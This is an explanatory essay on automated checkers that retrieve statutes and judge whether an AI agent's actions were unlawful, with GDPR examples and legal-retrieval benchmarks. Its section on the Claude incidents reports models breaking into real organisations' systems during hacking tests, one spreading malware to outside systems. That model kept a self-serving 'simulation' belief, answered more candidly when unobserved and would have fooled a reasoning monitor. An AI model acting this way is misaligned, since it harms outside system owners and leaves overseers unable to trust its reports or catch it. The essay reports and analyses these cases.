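# Using statute retrieval to tell whether an AI system's behavior breaks the law

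## When a statute applies to an act and when the act violates it

AI agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as browsing websites, sending email, filling in forms and spending money. Laws regulate much of this when people do it, so a company that runs agents, or an authority that supervises the company, has reason to ask whether any particular act by an agent broke the law.

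Asking a lawyer every time would be slow and expensive. A program could instead take a written description of what the agent did, search a collection of statutes for relevant provisions, and have a language model decide whether the agent violated any of them. Researchers have built and tested most of the parts of such a checker, though often for other purposes, such as helping lawyers search.

We can ask whether an AI agent's act complied with a rule whatever legal status agents turn out to have, even if the law does not recognise them as persons. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a startup whose agents do its market research and write its investment pitch, and asks whether the research agent kept to the applicable terms when it scraped websites (copied their contents automatically). *ScrapeBench* (2026) tests whether agents scrape websites legally, and found that looking up the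 legal documents did not improve agents' compliance. The main cause of violations was that agents misread the websites' terms of service. A checker built on the same kind of model could therefore retrieve the right rule and still misapply it.

### From a description to a verdict

The checker starts from a behavior description, a text that says what the AI system did and in what circumstances. In the retrieval step, a search program compares the description with the provisions in its collection and returns the few that are most likely to be relevant. In the selection step, the checker discards the provisions that do not apply to these facts. A language model then reasons through the conditions of each remaining provision and decides whether the conduct violated it. The output is a verdict of violation or no violation, with a citation of the provision behind it so that a person can look it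 up. Early mistakes are hard to correct, because if retrieval misses the one provision that the AI system violated, the later steps cannot recover it.

COLIEE, a competition in legal text processing, already runs a task close to this one. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026) describes the statute task, in which a system receives a legal question and picks out the relevant articles from a fixed collection of Japanese civil law. In the 2026 edition, the system also answers the question yes or no based on those articles. Most earlier systems retrieve articles by shared words or with a compact model, then rerank or filter the results before answering. Entrants are given a finished legal question, but for an AI agent, someone has to write the description of its conduct.

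Some technical vocabulary is unavoidable. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that can therefore answer questions in ordinary language. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with related meaning lie close together. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means having a language model answer with retrieved passages placed in its prompt, so that it does not have to rely on memory alone. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, write the standard form of the retrieval step like this, where x is the input and c₁ to c_N are the passages of the source document:

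retrieved(x) = the k passages cᵢ with the highest sim(emb(x), emb(cᵢ))

Here emb turns a text into its embedding, a list of numbers, and sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. The formula doesn't account for whether a passage applies to x, and this causes much of the trouble with checkers of this kind.

A statute is a written law enacted by a legislature. EU regulations count as statutes too. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), ends with a clause that makes it binding and directly applicable in every member state, so national parliaments don't have to pass it again. A provision is a single article, section or paragraph of a statute. An element is one of the conditions that must all hold for a provision to take effect or for someone to breach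 it. For example, the GDPR's main rule on territory has three elements: somebody processes personal data; they are a controller (the body that decides why and how to process the data) or a processor (a body that processes it on the controller's behalf); and the processing belongs to the activities of an establishment in the EU.

### Four thousand emails from Lyon

Suppose a company in Lyon deploys an AI agent that copies the names and work email addresses of 4,000 people from a public directory. The agent then emails each of them an advertisement without including the name of the company responsible or the source of the address.

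A search of the GDPR for this conduct should turn up at least six articles:

- Article 2 sets the material scope: automated processing of personal data, with exclusions such as purely household activity.
- Article 3 sets the territorial scope, including when the regulation reaches companies outside the EU.
- Article 4 contains the definitions, among them those of personal data, processing and controller.
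- Article 6 makes processing lawful only on at least one of six grounds, such as consent or legitimate interests.
- Article 13 lists what a controller must tell people when it collects data from them.
- Article 14 lists what a controller must tell people when it obtained their data some other way.

Articles 2 and 3 only set out what the GDPR covers, and Article 4 only defines terms, so nobody can violate them. A checker still needs all three to establish that the GDPR governs the emails, but such provisions are easy to leave out. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents that overstep their limits while using tools, keeps a provision only if one could use it directly to find an agent in violation. Its instructions therefore exclude scope clauses, and also definitions unless the definition itself settles that the conduct is unlawful. This is a sensible way to list things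 agents must not do, but if the list were a checker's entire database, the model would have to rely on memory for the scope of each law.

The six candidate articles also all come from one statute, the GDPR. EUR-Lex's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, the EU's official summary, lists a separate directive on privacy in electronic communications among the related laws, and a search confined to the GDPR would miss it.

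### Sharing a topic, applying, and being violated

A provision can share a topic with an act without applying to it, and it can apply to an act that does not violate it. People who build legal search tools confuse these relations fairly often, partly because "relevant" can describe all three.

The weakest relation between a statute and an act is a shared topic. The EU has a directive on how police and criminal justice authorities process personal data. The Lyon emails also involve processing personal data, so a search engine could reasonably return the directive. But it covers processing by the relevant authorities for law enforcement, as EUR-Lex's summary explains, so it does not apply to a company sending advertisements.

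Van Opijnen and Santos, in *On the Concept of Relevance in Legal Information Retrieval*, separate five kinds of relevance. Algorithmic relevance is the match the system computes between a query and a document. Topical relevance means that the document deals with the subject of the query. Situational relevance is the document's usefulness for the searcher's task. The other two kinds concern the searcher's information needs and the document's standing within the law. Applicability differs from all five because it is a relation between a rule and some facts, and does not depend on who is searching or why. *LexPath* (2026) points out that articles with similar wording or topics may differ in their scope or conditions of applicability, and that embedding methods struggle to tell such articles apart.

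So what does it take for a provision to apply? Sun and colleagues give the general answer for any conditional rule: it applies to an input if its condition holds for that input. For statutes one can split the condition up. Write p for the provision and x for the act together with its circumstances, and read ∧ as "and":

applies(p, x) = place(p, x) ∧ date(p, x) ∧ persons(p, x) ∧ acts(p, x)

The place condition holds if the act falls within the provision's jurisdiction, and the date condition holds if the provision was in force for the act at the time. The person condition holds if the provision covers this sort of person or body, and the act condition holds if it covers this sort of conduct. In the GDPR, a checker would look for the place condition in Article 3, the act condition in Article 2, and part of the person condition in Article 4's definition of "controller".

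Search engines have trouble with the date condition. Van Opijnen and Santos count finding the law that applied at the time of the events among the recurrent difficulties of legal search. The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, two years after its adoption (Council of the EU, *The general data protection regulation*), and amendments to it are now planned. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook*, a press release of 21 October 2026, announced that the Council had agreed its position on simplifying the data protection rules. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that the EU institutions had yet to negotiate with each other. In mid-November the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned on its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*. A checker that retrieved the proposed text would be judging the emails by rules that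 were not yet law.

Computer scientists have written similar formulas for use in software. In *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), an article of law becomes active for a case only if a subject condition, an object condition and a conduct condition all hold. The subject condition specifies what sort of person the article addresses, such as an employee or a state functionary, and the person must meet every requirement in it. The object condition lists the interests that the article protects, and the case must touch at least one of them. The conduct condition requires at least one act of the type the article regulates.

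This structure makes it easier to show that a provision does not apply than to show that it does. One failed condition excludes the provision, but to establish that it applies, the checker needs facts showing that every condition holds.

Violation takes more. With ¬ for "not":

violates(p, x) = applies(p, x) ∧ breach(p, x) ∧ ¬exception(p, x)

An act violates a provision if it fails to do what the provision requires or does what it forbids. If all 4,000 people had validly consented to the Lyon company copying their addresses and using them for advertising, Article 6 would still have applied to the company's use of the addresses, but the company would have complied with it. A checker can show that an agent's act is unlawful by finding one provision it violates, but showing that the act is lawful is harder because the checker must rule out a violation of every provision.

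*GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides legal judgments about privacy in the same way, into whether the law applies to a case and whether the conduct complied with it. It sorts the clauses of the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the American rules on health information, into those that permit a transfer of information, those that forbid one, and the rest, such as definitions and exceptions. It counts 269 permissions and 40 prohibitions, so a clause that fits the facts perfectly may well permit the conduct rather than forbid it.

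Exceptions complicate the formula. Navarro (2022), in *Presupuestos y consecuencias de la aplicabilidad*, gives the example of homicide. Article 79 of the Argentine penal code covers every case in which one person kills another, including killings in self-defence, yet a judge must not impose the penalty on someone who killed in self-defence. Navarro says the article applies internally to such a case, because it regulates the case, but not externally, because judges may not use it to decide the case. *Applicability of Legal Norms* (2004) draws the same distinction between the cases within a norm's scope and the cases in which officials must use the norm to justify a decision.

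Jorge Rodríguez, the legal theorist whose book Navarro is answering, thinks the distinction never makes a practical difference, because a norm regulates a case if and only if judges must use it. They disagree even about a law that a legislature has passed but that is not yet in force. Rodríguez holds that it regulates nothing yet, while Navarro holds that it does regulate cases but that a higher norm forbids judges to apply it.

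Whether exceptions are part of applicability hardly matters for a checker's verdict. If a provision is said to apply only where no exception does, exactly the same acts are violations. Legislators also treat exceptions inconsistently. Article 2 of the GDPR excludes household activity from the regulation altogether, so that exclusion is a condition of applicability, while a killing in self-defence stays within the scope of Article 79. But the choice does affect how one scores the selection step. A system that reports Article 79 as applicable to a killing in self-defence is right in Navarro's internal sense of applicability and wrong in the external one. Keeping exceptions as a separate term seems better, if only because a reader can then see which exceptions the checker considered.

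A gold label is the answer that a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, treats as correct. Legal experts usually assign it, or researchers take it from court records. Each question in COLIEE's training data comes with a gold set of relevant articles and a gold yes or no. *ALARB* (2025), an Arabic benchmark, gives a model the facts of a case and four articles to choose from, and the correct choice is an article that the court cited. This kind of label comes closer to what Navarro calls external applicability, because it records what a court used to justify its decision. A court need not cite every provision that governs the facts, so the label can leave out articles that apply.

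Some of the errors a benchmark counts against a checker will be errors in the answer key, because experts also miss provisions. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested a retrieval system called STARA on questions about unemployment law in all 50 US states. STARA reported some provisions that weren't in the answer key, and these were counted as errors. When the researchers checked them against the state codes, they found that many were correct, and STARA's measured accuracy rose to 92%. The paper notes that even specialists at a federal agency may overlook critical provisions.

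## Describing an AI agent's behavior as legal facts

A checker evaluates a text describing what the agent did, rather than the act itself. That text is based on the agent trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. A tool call is an instruction the model sends to another program, such as one that delivers email.

For the Lyon emails, the trace might contain the company's instruction to advertise a product, a series of requests for pages of the directory, a table of 4,000 names and addresses, the wording of the advertisement, and 4,000 calls to an email program, each with a confirmation. It doesn't contain the words "controller", "personal data" or "processing". To turn the trace into a behavior description, the writer (a person or another language model) first groups the calls into acts, so that 4,000 deliveries become one mailing. The writer then replaces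 technical identifiers with things that laws deal with. For example, a string of characters becomes a person's work address, and an account name becomes a company in Lyon. Next, the writer adds circumstances that the trace doesn't contain, such as whether the recipients had agreed to any of this. Finally, the writer removes legally irrelevant details.

Deciding what to leave out of the description is hard because it requires some idea of which laws might apply, and the checker only searches for laws once it has the description. Someone who doesn't know about Article 14 of the GDPR has little reason to mention where the addresses came from. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems to follow the law, suggests testing how well AI systems identify legally relevant facts. A checker could also make two passes, first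 searching with a rough description to see which facts the retrieved provisions depend on, and then going back for those facts.

### Facts that never reach the trace

Some facts can't be recovered from the trace because it never contained them. The trace shows that an email was sent, but any record that the recipient consented by ticking a box two years earlier would be in a customer database. Similarly, a successful login shows that the password worked, but not whether the owner authorised the login. A file's address doesn't reveal who owns the file or its copyright.

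Logs often contain server addresses, but the servers' location is only one of several that could matter legally. Others are where the system operates, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the affected people live. Kolt and colleagues list all of these, and suggest that a system could work out the jurisdiction from geolocation data, information about the user or deployer, and any agreement that specifies which law applies. A company could attach this sort of information to its traces, along with consent records and the agent's written permissions.

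Facts about what the deploying company knew are harder to include, because the evidence is in staff messages, test reports and people's memories, and the company may be reluctant to share it.

### One missing fact in the Lyon emails

Suppose the description reads: "A company in Lyon used an AI agent to email an advertisement to 4,000 people, without naming the company responsible or the source of the addresses." This is all true, but it omits one fact from the original story, that the addresses came from a public directory.

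Without knowing where the company got the addresses, the checker can't tell whether Article 13 or Article 14 governs its duty to inform people. If the recipients typed their addresses into the company's own sign-up form, Article 13 applies. It doesn't require the company to state a source, and it requires the company to inform people when it collects their data, so a later email that omits the information is only weak evidence of a breach. If the addresses came from a directory, Article 14 applies. The company must then disclose the source, and if it uses the data to contact people, it must inform them by the first message at the latest, so the same email is probably a breach.

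Other omissions cause different problems. If the description leaves out Lyon, the checker can't settle the question of territorial scope under Article 3, so it can't tell whether the regulation applies at all. If the description leaves out the recipients' consent, a lawful use of their addresses looks like a violation of Article 6.

One remedy is to let each condition in the applicability formula be true, false or unknown. If at least one condition is unknown and none is false, the checker should request the missing fact, but language models often guess it instead.

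### How models cope with poor descriptions

In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) collect research on what happens when the facts are poorly prepared. They focus on people who go to court without a lawyer and ask a chatbot for help. They argue that legal benchmarks measure an upper bound on performance, because experts have already organized the facts and removed the irrelevant ones. No expert has done this for an automatically written description of an agent's behavior.

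The most worrying findings concern missing facts. Yang and colleagues (2025), whom Lou and Shin cite, gave models prompts that omitted necessary information, and 41.1% of the time the models answered using an assumed value without saying so. Accuracy fell by as much as 20 percentage points compared with complete prompts. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that training models to reason made them more accurate on reasoning tests but worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average. These were general tests rather than legal ones, and models have improved a good deal since, so the exact figures may no longer hold. But this kind of failure would be particularly bad in a checker, because a verdict based on an assumption that nobody consented would look the same as one based on a verified fact.

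Lou and Shin also ran a small experiment in which they added noise to 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams. In one version they put a typo in every second, third or fourth word. In another they placed blocks of 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before and after the question, and in a third they scattered such sentences through it. Three small OpenAI models generally became less accurate, and their ranking changed. Lou and Shin acknowledge that the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect, and the experiment didn't test what happens when facts are missing. Noise is probably the lesser problem for a checker, since software can remove typos and padding but can't recover facts that nobody recorded.

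The length of an agent's trace could still matter. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models used information much less well when it was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was at the beginning or end. A trace can run to thousands of steps, and the step that decides the legal question could be anywhere in it.

Human writers have trouble too. In a study with a mock online court, lay people and lawyers wrote claims from the same facts. The lay writers were worse at reporting the legally relevant details. Retired judges, who didn't know who wrote each claim, rated the lay writers' claims lower overall, though there were outliers in both directions. So an engineer who summarises a trace for a checker may well leave out a legally relevant detail.

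### Who can violate a statute

Even a complete description can fail to satisfy the person condition, because an AI agent isn't a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes expressly denying AI personhood. Elsewhere, the law treats AI systems as property. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow or a rock to do so, because no law currently applies to them.

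"The AI violated the law" can therefore mean two things. The first is that a person or company is responsible for what the agent did. The Lyon case is easy on this reading. The GDPR imposes its duties on the controller, which here is the company, because it decided why and how to use the addresses. It makes little difference whether an agent or a person sent the messages.

Mukherjee and Chang imagine a harder case, in which a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system launches other agents without being asked, and they copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user's request was lawful and very general, and Mukherjee and Chang think it is too remote from the copying to make the copying the user's own act. People are usually liable for someone else's infringement only if they knew about it or had the right and ability to supervise it,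 and neither may be true of the user. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls such cases a "responsibility gap", a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias.

The other meaning is that the act would have been unlawful if a human had done it. Kolt and colleagues propose this as a standard for designing AI systems, which would follow "the legal rules that would apply as if such systems were human actors", whether or not those rules actually bind them. They find some support for it in two recent state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act. Both refer to conduct by AI models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. In the notation used earlier:

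violates_as_if(p, x) = violates(p, x′)

Here x′ is the same act in the same circumstances, with a human in the agent's place.

O'Keefe calls this the Fictive Approach. He grants that it needs no change in the law and is probably what people mean when they say that a chatbot infringed copyright, but he prefers to impose real legal duties on AI agents. Imposing such duties is part of the proposal in *Law-Following AI* (2025) to build agents that obey the law.

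His main objection to the fictive standard is that x′ may make no sense. Agents may soon copy themselves, talk to hundreds of people at once or erase their own memories, and a court would have to decide whether an act that no human could perform would be illegal if a human performed it. The standard also fails for any future law that addresses only AI agents, since no human could violate such a law. An employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee actually committed one, so a fictive wrong would not make the employer liable unless that law also changed.

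These objections are more serious for a court than for a checker, which only has to flag acts for review. Sending 4,000 emails is tedious, but a person could do it. The Lyon case does raise another difficulty, because one has to choose which human to imagine. An employee who sent the emails for the company would not normally be the controller, so Article 14 would put no duty on her, and the company would be in breach. The fictive standard works best for rules that bind everybody, such as most of the criminal law. For rules that bind businesses, a checker should use the first reading. It should report which of the two it used with its verdict.

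### Intent and knowledge

Many offences also require a mental element (*mens rea*), such as intending the result or knowing a particular fact. Krook discusses an English case that ended in 2023, in which a man told a chatbot companion about his plan to kill the Queen and the chatbot replied approvingly. Krook argues that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English law requires very little encouragement. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime, and we can't tell from the chat log whether the chatbot did, even though the log contains everything it said.

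Kolt and colleagues accept that concepts such as intent can't be applied straightforwardly to AI systems. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) distinguishes two positions on how to determine a subject's mental state. Realists want to know the subject's actual mental state, as the subject experiences it. Interpretivists ascribe whatever mental state best explains and predicts the subject's behavior, an approach associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The workshop's participants split evenly between the two positions on humans. For AI systems, most favoured some form of interpretivism, though many remained sceptical about ascribing mental states to AI at all.

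Interpretivism is the only practical option for a checker that reads traces, since a trace is a record of behavior. In Mukherjee and Chang's version, an AI system's goal-directedness stands in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the care it took. They use these as evidence about the humans who built, deployed or used the system, and don't claim that the system itself is guilty.

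Many rules have no mental element. Article 14 requires a company to inform people, and a company that forgot has still failed to do so. But in a computer intrusion case, the outcome may depend on the mental element.

### The Claude incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which disclosed that three of its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised its account of the first three. In every case, the prompt asked the model to break into a fictional target and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. None of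 the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

Would this have been a crime if a human had done it? Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is a convenient test, leaving aside whether British law would cover these events. A person commits the offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows that it is. The facts needed for a verdict come from different places:

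| Fact | Is it in the trace? |
|---|---|
| The model was trying to gain access | Yes, in the task, the stated plans and the tool calls |
| The target belonged to an outside organisation | Partly: the results contained strong clues |
| The owner had not authorised the access | No: one has to ask the owner and read the testing contracts |
| The model knew that the access was unauthorised | Only indirectly, through its stated reasoning and its behavior |
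| The company knew that the internet connection was open | No |

The models differ on the knowledge element. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company from the test network and the name matched the fictional target's. A human who sincerely thought this would have been reckless, but arguably would not have known that the access was unauthorised. When Anthropic reran parts of the trace with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. This is some evidence that the assumption affected what it did.

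An internal research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Much later it realised the mistake and stopped. Anthropic notes that it may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns. A checker would have to identify the step at which the model realised the internet was real, since the same kind of act could be innocent before that step and criminal after it.

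Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case. It uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment looked like the real internet and that the step it was considering would not be acceptable there. It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all and kept to that conclusion for the rest of the run.

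Anthropic tested that stated belief in several ways. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the run one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to say so, but did not significantly change what it did. Only telling it unambiguously that the system was live deterred it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to continue in 22% of the reruns. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when researchers told it that no operator would read the answer.

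Many legal systems count people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. On an interpretivist view, Mythos 5 comes fairly close to meeting this standard. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal state gave only weak indications either way. This evidence would not justify a confident verdict from a checker that the knowledge element was or wasn't met.

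Anthropic's two accounts of the same traces show how much can depend on the wording of a description. In July the company wrote that Claude had acted under a "false belief" that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. A checker given that sentence would find the knowledge element missing and report no violation. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had said. It now describes Claude's reasoning as biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue.

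The September finding that the models' behavior was misaligned also doesn't establish whether it was illegal. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) distinguishes three kinds of behavior by AI agents: deviant behavior departs from technical, social or ethical expectations, unlawful behavior breaks a codified rule, and criminal behavior falls under criminal law. Misalignment in Anthropic's sense is a kind of deviance, and it doesn't always involve breaking a law. An agent can also break a law while doing exactly what its developer intended.

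On the first reading, where a person or company must be responsible, the traces are even less useful. Anthropic stated in July that neither it nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, had known about the open connection until the review that uncovered the incidents. If so, it seems unlikely that anyone at either company could have known about the intrusions as they happened. Negligence would be a separate question, and Anthropic conceded that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these cases with one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, where testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it also took unauthorised actions on the live internet. That difference could matter a great deal in determining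 who was at fault, and it concerns decisions people made before the trace began.

The incidents also show a risk of having a language model write the description. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A behavior description should therefore record that the model *wrote* that it was in a simulation, list the evidence it had received by then, and leave open whether it believed this.

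## Retrieving candidate provisions with text embeddings

Once the checker has a behavior description, it has to find the provisions that might apply. A country's statutes are much too long to fit in a prompt, so most systems search them with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Researchers call this dense retrieval.

### From a statute book to a ranked list

A program starts by splitting the statutes into provisions, usually one per article. *A Statutory Article Retrieval Dataset in French* (Louis and Spanakis, 2022) covers 32 Belgian legal codes, in which the median article has 77 words and the longest has 5,790. The very long articles are mostly general provisions that define terms for a whole code. Some embedding models accept only 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so programmers often cut long articles into overlapping pieces, which can separate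 a rule from its exception. *Statutory Article Retrieval from Arabic Judicial Narratives* (Shibli, Alhothali and Alharigy, 2026) keeps every article whole to avoid this, and puts the name of the law and the chapter before the article's text.

An embedding model then turns each provision into a list of numbers, often more than a thousand of them. This happens once, in advance. When a behavior description arrives, the model embeds it too, and the program computes the cosine similarity between the description q and every provision a:

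cos(q, a) = (q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + … + q_d a_d) / (‖q‖ × ‖a‖)

Here d is the number of entries in each list, and ‖q‖ is the geometric length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program ranks the provisions by score and keeps the k highest.

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and the description of the Lyon emails came out as (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. If Article 14 of the GDPR came out as (8, 4, 1), which has length 9, the cosine would be (16 + 8 + 1) / (3 × 9) = 25/27, or 0.93. With invented embeddings for six more provisions, the ranking might look like this:

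| Rank | Provision | Embedding | Cosine | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GDPR Article 13 (data collected from the person) | (6, 3, 2) | 0.95 | No |
| 2 | GDPR Article 14 (data obtained some other way) | (8, 4, 1) | 0.93 | Yes |
| 3 | Police data directive, scope | (6, 2, 3) | 0.90 | No |
| 4 | GDPR Article 6 (lawful grounds) | (1, 2, 2) | 0.89 | Yes |
| 5 | GDPR Article 2 (material scope) | (2, 3, 6) | 0.76 | Yes |
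| 6 | GDPR Article 4 (definitions) | (0, 3, 4) | 0.67 | Yes |
| 7 | GDPR Article 3 (territorial scope) | (0, 5, 12) | 0.56 | Yes |

The usual measure of such a list is recall@k, the share of the correct provisions that appear among the first k results:

recall@k = (correct provisions among the first k) / (all correct provisions)

Five provisions in the table are correct. The first three results include one of them, so recall@3 is 20%. The first five include three, so recall@5 is 60%. The checker would have to keep all seven results to reach 100%. Researchers average recall@k over many questions.

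### Matching words with BM25

The older way to search is to count shared words. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for every word t in the query:

BM25(q, a) = Σₜ [ tf × (k₁ + 1) / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |a|/L)) ] × log[ (N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5) ]

In this formula, tf is the number of times the word occurs in the provision, |a| is the provision's length in words, L is the average length, N is the number of provisions in the collection, and df is the number that contain the word. The settings k₁ and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. The first factor grows more and more slowly as the word is repeated, and it is smaller in long provisions. The second factor is larger for rarer words. In a collection of 1,000 provisions, it is 4.65 for a word found in 9 of them and 0.41 for a word found in 400. If each word occurs once in a provision of average length, the first factor is 1 for both, so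 the rarer word counts about eleven times as much.

In keyword search, a word that doesn't occur in the provision adds nothing to the provision's score, even if it means nearly the same as a word that does. The Lyon description contains "public directory", while Article 14 has "publicly accessible sources". The wording can differ much more than this. *GreekBarRetrieval* (Beta, Chlapanis et al., 2026) gives the example of a pharmacist who, because of a personal quarrel, refuses life-saving medicine to a man having a heart crisis. The official answer is attempted homicide by omission, but nothing in the story resembles the wording of a homicide statute. Embeddings are supposed to match texts that are related in meaning even when they share few words.

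### The Belgian benchmark

Louis and Spanakis built BSARD, an early large test of whether text embeddings can find the relevant provisions. It has 1,108 questions, based on emails from Belgian citizens to a legal advice organisation, and 22,633 statutory articles to search. Six jurists wrote the questions in everyday language and recorded the articles that answer them. Most questions have fewer than five correct articles, but one has 109.

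On the 222 test questions, BM25, which matches words, reached a recall@100 of 51.3%. A French language model used as an embedder without further training reached only 4.2%. Louis and Spanakis then trained the same model on the other 886 questions to move each question's embedding closer to those of its correct articles and away from those of others. Recall@100 rose to 71.6%, and to 74.8% when they used separate models for questions and articles.

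The best embedders now beat BM25 even without training on Belgian law. *Bilingual BSARD* (Lotfi, Banar and colleagues, 2025) added Dutch versions of the questions and articles and tested many newer models. Without this training, the commercial model voyage-3 scored 77.7% in French, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 75.7% in Dutch, compared with 40.2% for BM25 in Dutch. Several small embedders without this training still did worse than BM25 in French.

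Even with a hundred results allowed, the best of these systems missed more than a fifth of the correct articles. *STARD* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a better recall@100 for China, 90.7% with the best method tested. Its dataset has 1,543 questions from members of the public and 55,348 articles. However, two annotators labelled each question, and the dataset excludes those on which they disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. Agreement on individual articles was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

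### Newer models and longer stories

*The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025) is probably the broadest recent comparison of embedders on legal texts. MLEB has ten sets of questions from several jurisdictions. It scores models with nDCG@10, which rewards placing correct results near the top of the first ten. In October 2025, Kanon 2 Embedder led the 21 models with 86.0 out of 100, followed by Voyage 3 Large with 85.7. Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2 Embedder, also made the benchmark.

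None of the ten tasks behind these high scores requires finding statutory provisions from a set of facts, which is what a checker has to do. The British and Irish tasks match a law with its official summary. The closest task starts from the facts of GDPR cases, but the correct result is a description of what the court or regulator decided.

GreekBarRetrieval comes closer, with 283 queries that each combine a question from the Greek bar exam with the facts of the case. The queries average about 290 words, and the system has to find the right articles among 6,308. Queries often include irrelevant facts, and about a fifth need articles from more than one statute. Google's Gemini-001 embedder had the highest recall@100, at 77%, compared with 67% for the open model Qwen3-8B and 36% for BM25. Within the first ten results, Gemini-001 found 48% of the correct articles. The answer key lists only the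 articles cited in the official solutions, so it may be incomplete.

The average Greek article has 108 words, so 100 articles come to about 11,000 words. Current language models can easily process that much text, so keeping 100 candidates rather than ten makes sense. But about a quarter of the articles the checker needs would still be missing.

The Saudi study by Shibli and colleagues shows that a good overall score can hide near-total failure on one law. It used the facts of 200 synthetic divorce cases as queries to search 381 articles from two laws, the Family Law and the Law of Evidence. Most cases cite both. The best embedder, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, placed at least one correct article in its first ten results in 99% of cases. But its recall@10 was 71% for family articles and 0.3% for evidence articles. None of the sixteen embedders got above 2% on the evidence articles.

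An embedding represents the whole story, and a story about a divorce is mostly about family law. Whether WhatsApp messages count as evidence is a small part of it, so family articles probably fill the top of the list. Searching each law separately helped somewhat, raising recall@10 on the evidence articles to 20%. The Lyon emails could have the same problem, because a description full of names and addresses might retrieve data protection rules and miss the separate rules on electronic marketing. Recall averaged over all provisions wouldn't reveal this, so developers should measure recall for each area of law.

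### Bar Exam QA and Housing Statute QA

*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) aims to test searches in which the query and the correct text share few words. Each question has both a correct passage and a correct answer, so that the benchmark can also test whether better searches lead to better answers.

Bar Exam QA consists of multiple-choice questions for American lawyers, 1,195 from past exams and 1,815 from a commercial preparation book. Each describes a short fictional dispute and offers four answers. The system searches about 857,000 passages, mainly paragraphs of court decisions and entries from a legal encyclopedia, so this is not strictly a test of statute retrieval. For questions from the preparation book, the correct passage is the explanation in the answer key. For questions from past exams, a law student identified the relevant rule,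 searched a legal database for cases that state it, and picked a short passage.

Housing Statute QA does use statutes. Its 6,853 yes-or-no questions come from a database of American eviction law, for which legally trained researchers looked up the answers in each state. One question is whether a landlord can evict a tenant for endangering property. The collection has 1.8 million provisions, but the system searches only those from the relevant state or territory, which number between about 11,000 and 156,000.

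Zheng and colleagues measured word overlap as the cosine similarity between the word counts of the question and those of the correct passage, giving more weight to rare words. The average was 0.07 for Bar Exam QA and 0.09 for Housing Statute QA, compared with 0.27 for Natural Questions and 0.26 for HotpotQA, two ordinary search benchmarks. COLIEE's case-law task also averaged 0.27, so a legal benchmark can have as much word overlap as an ordinary one.

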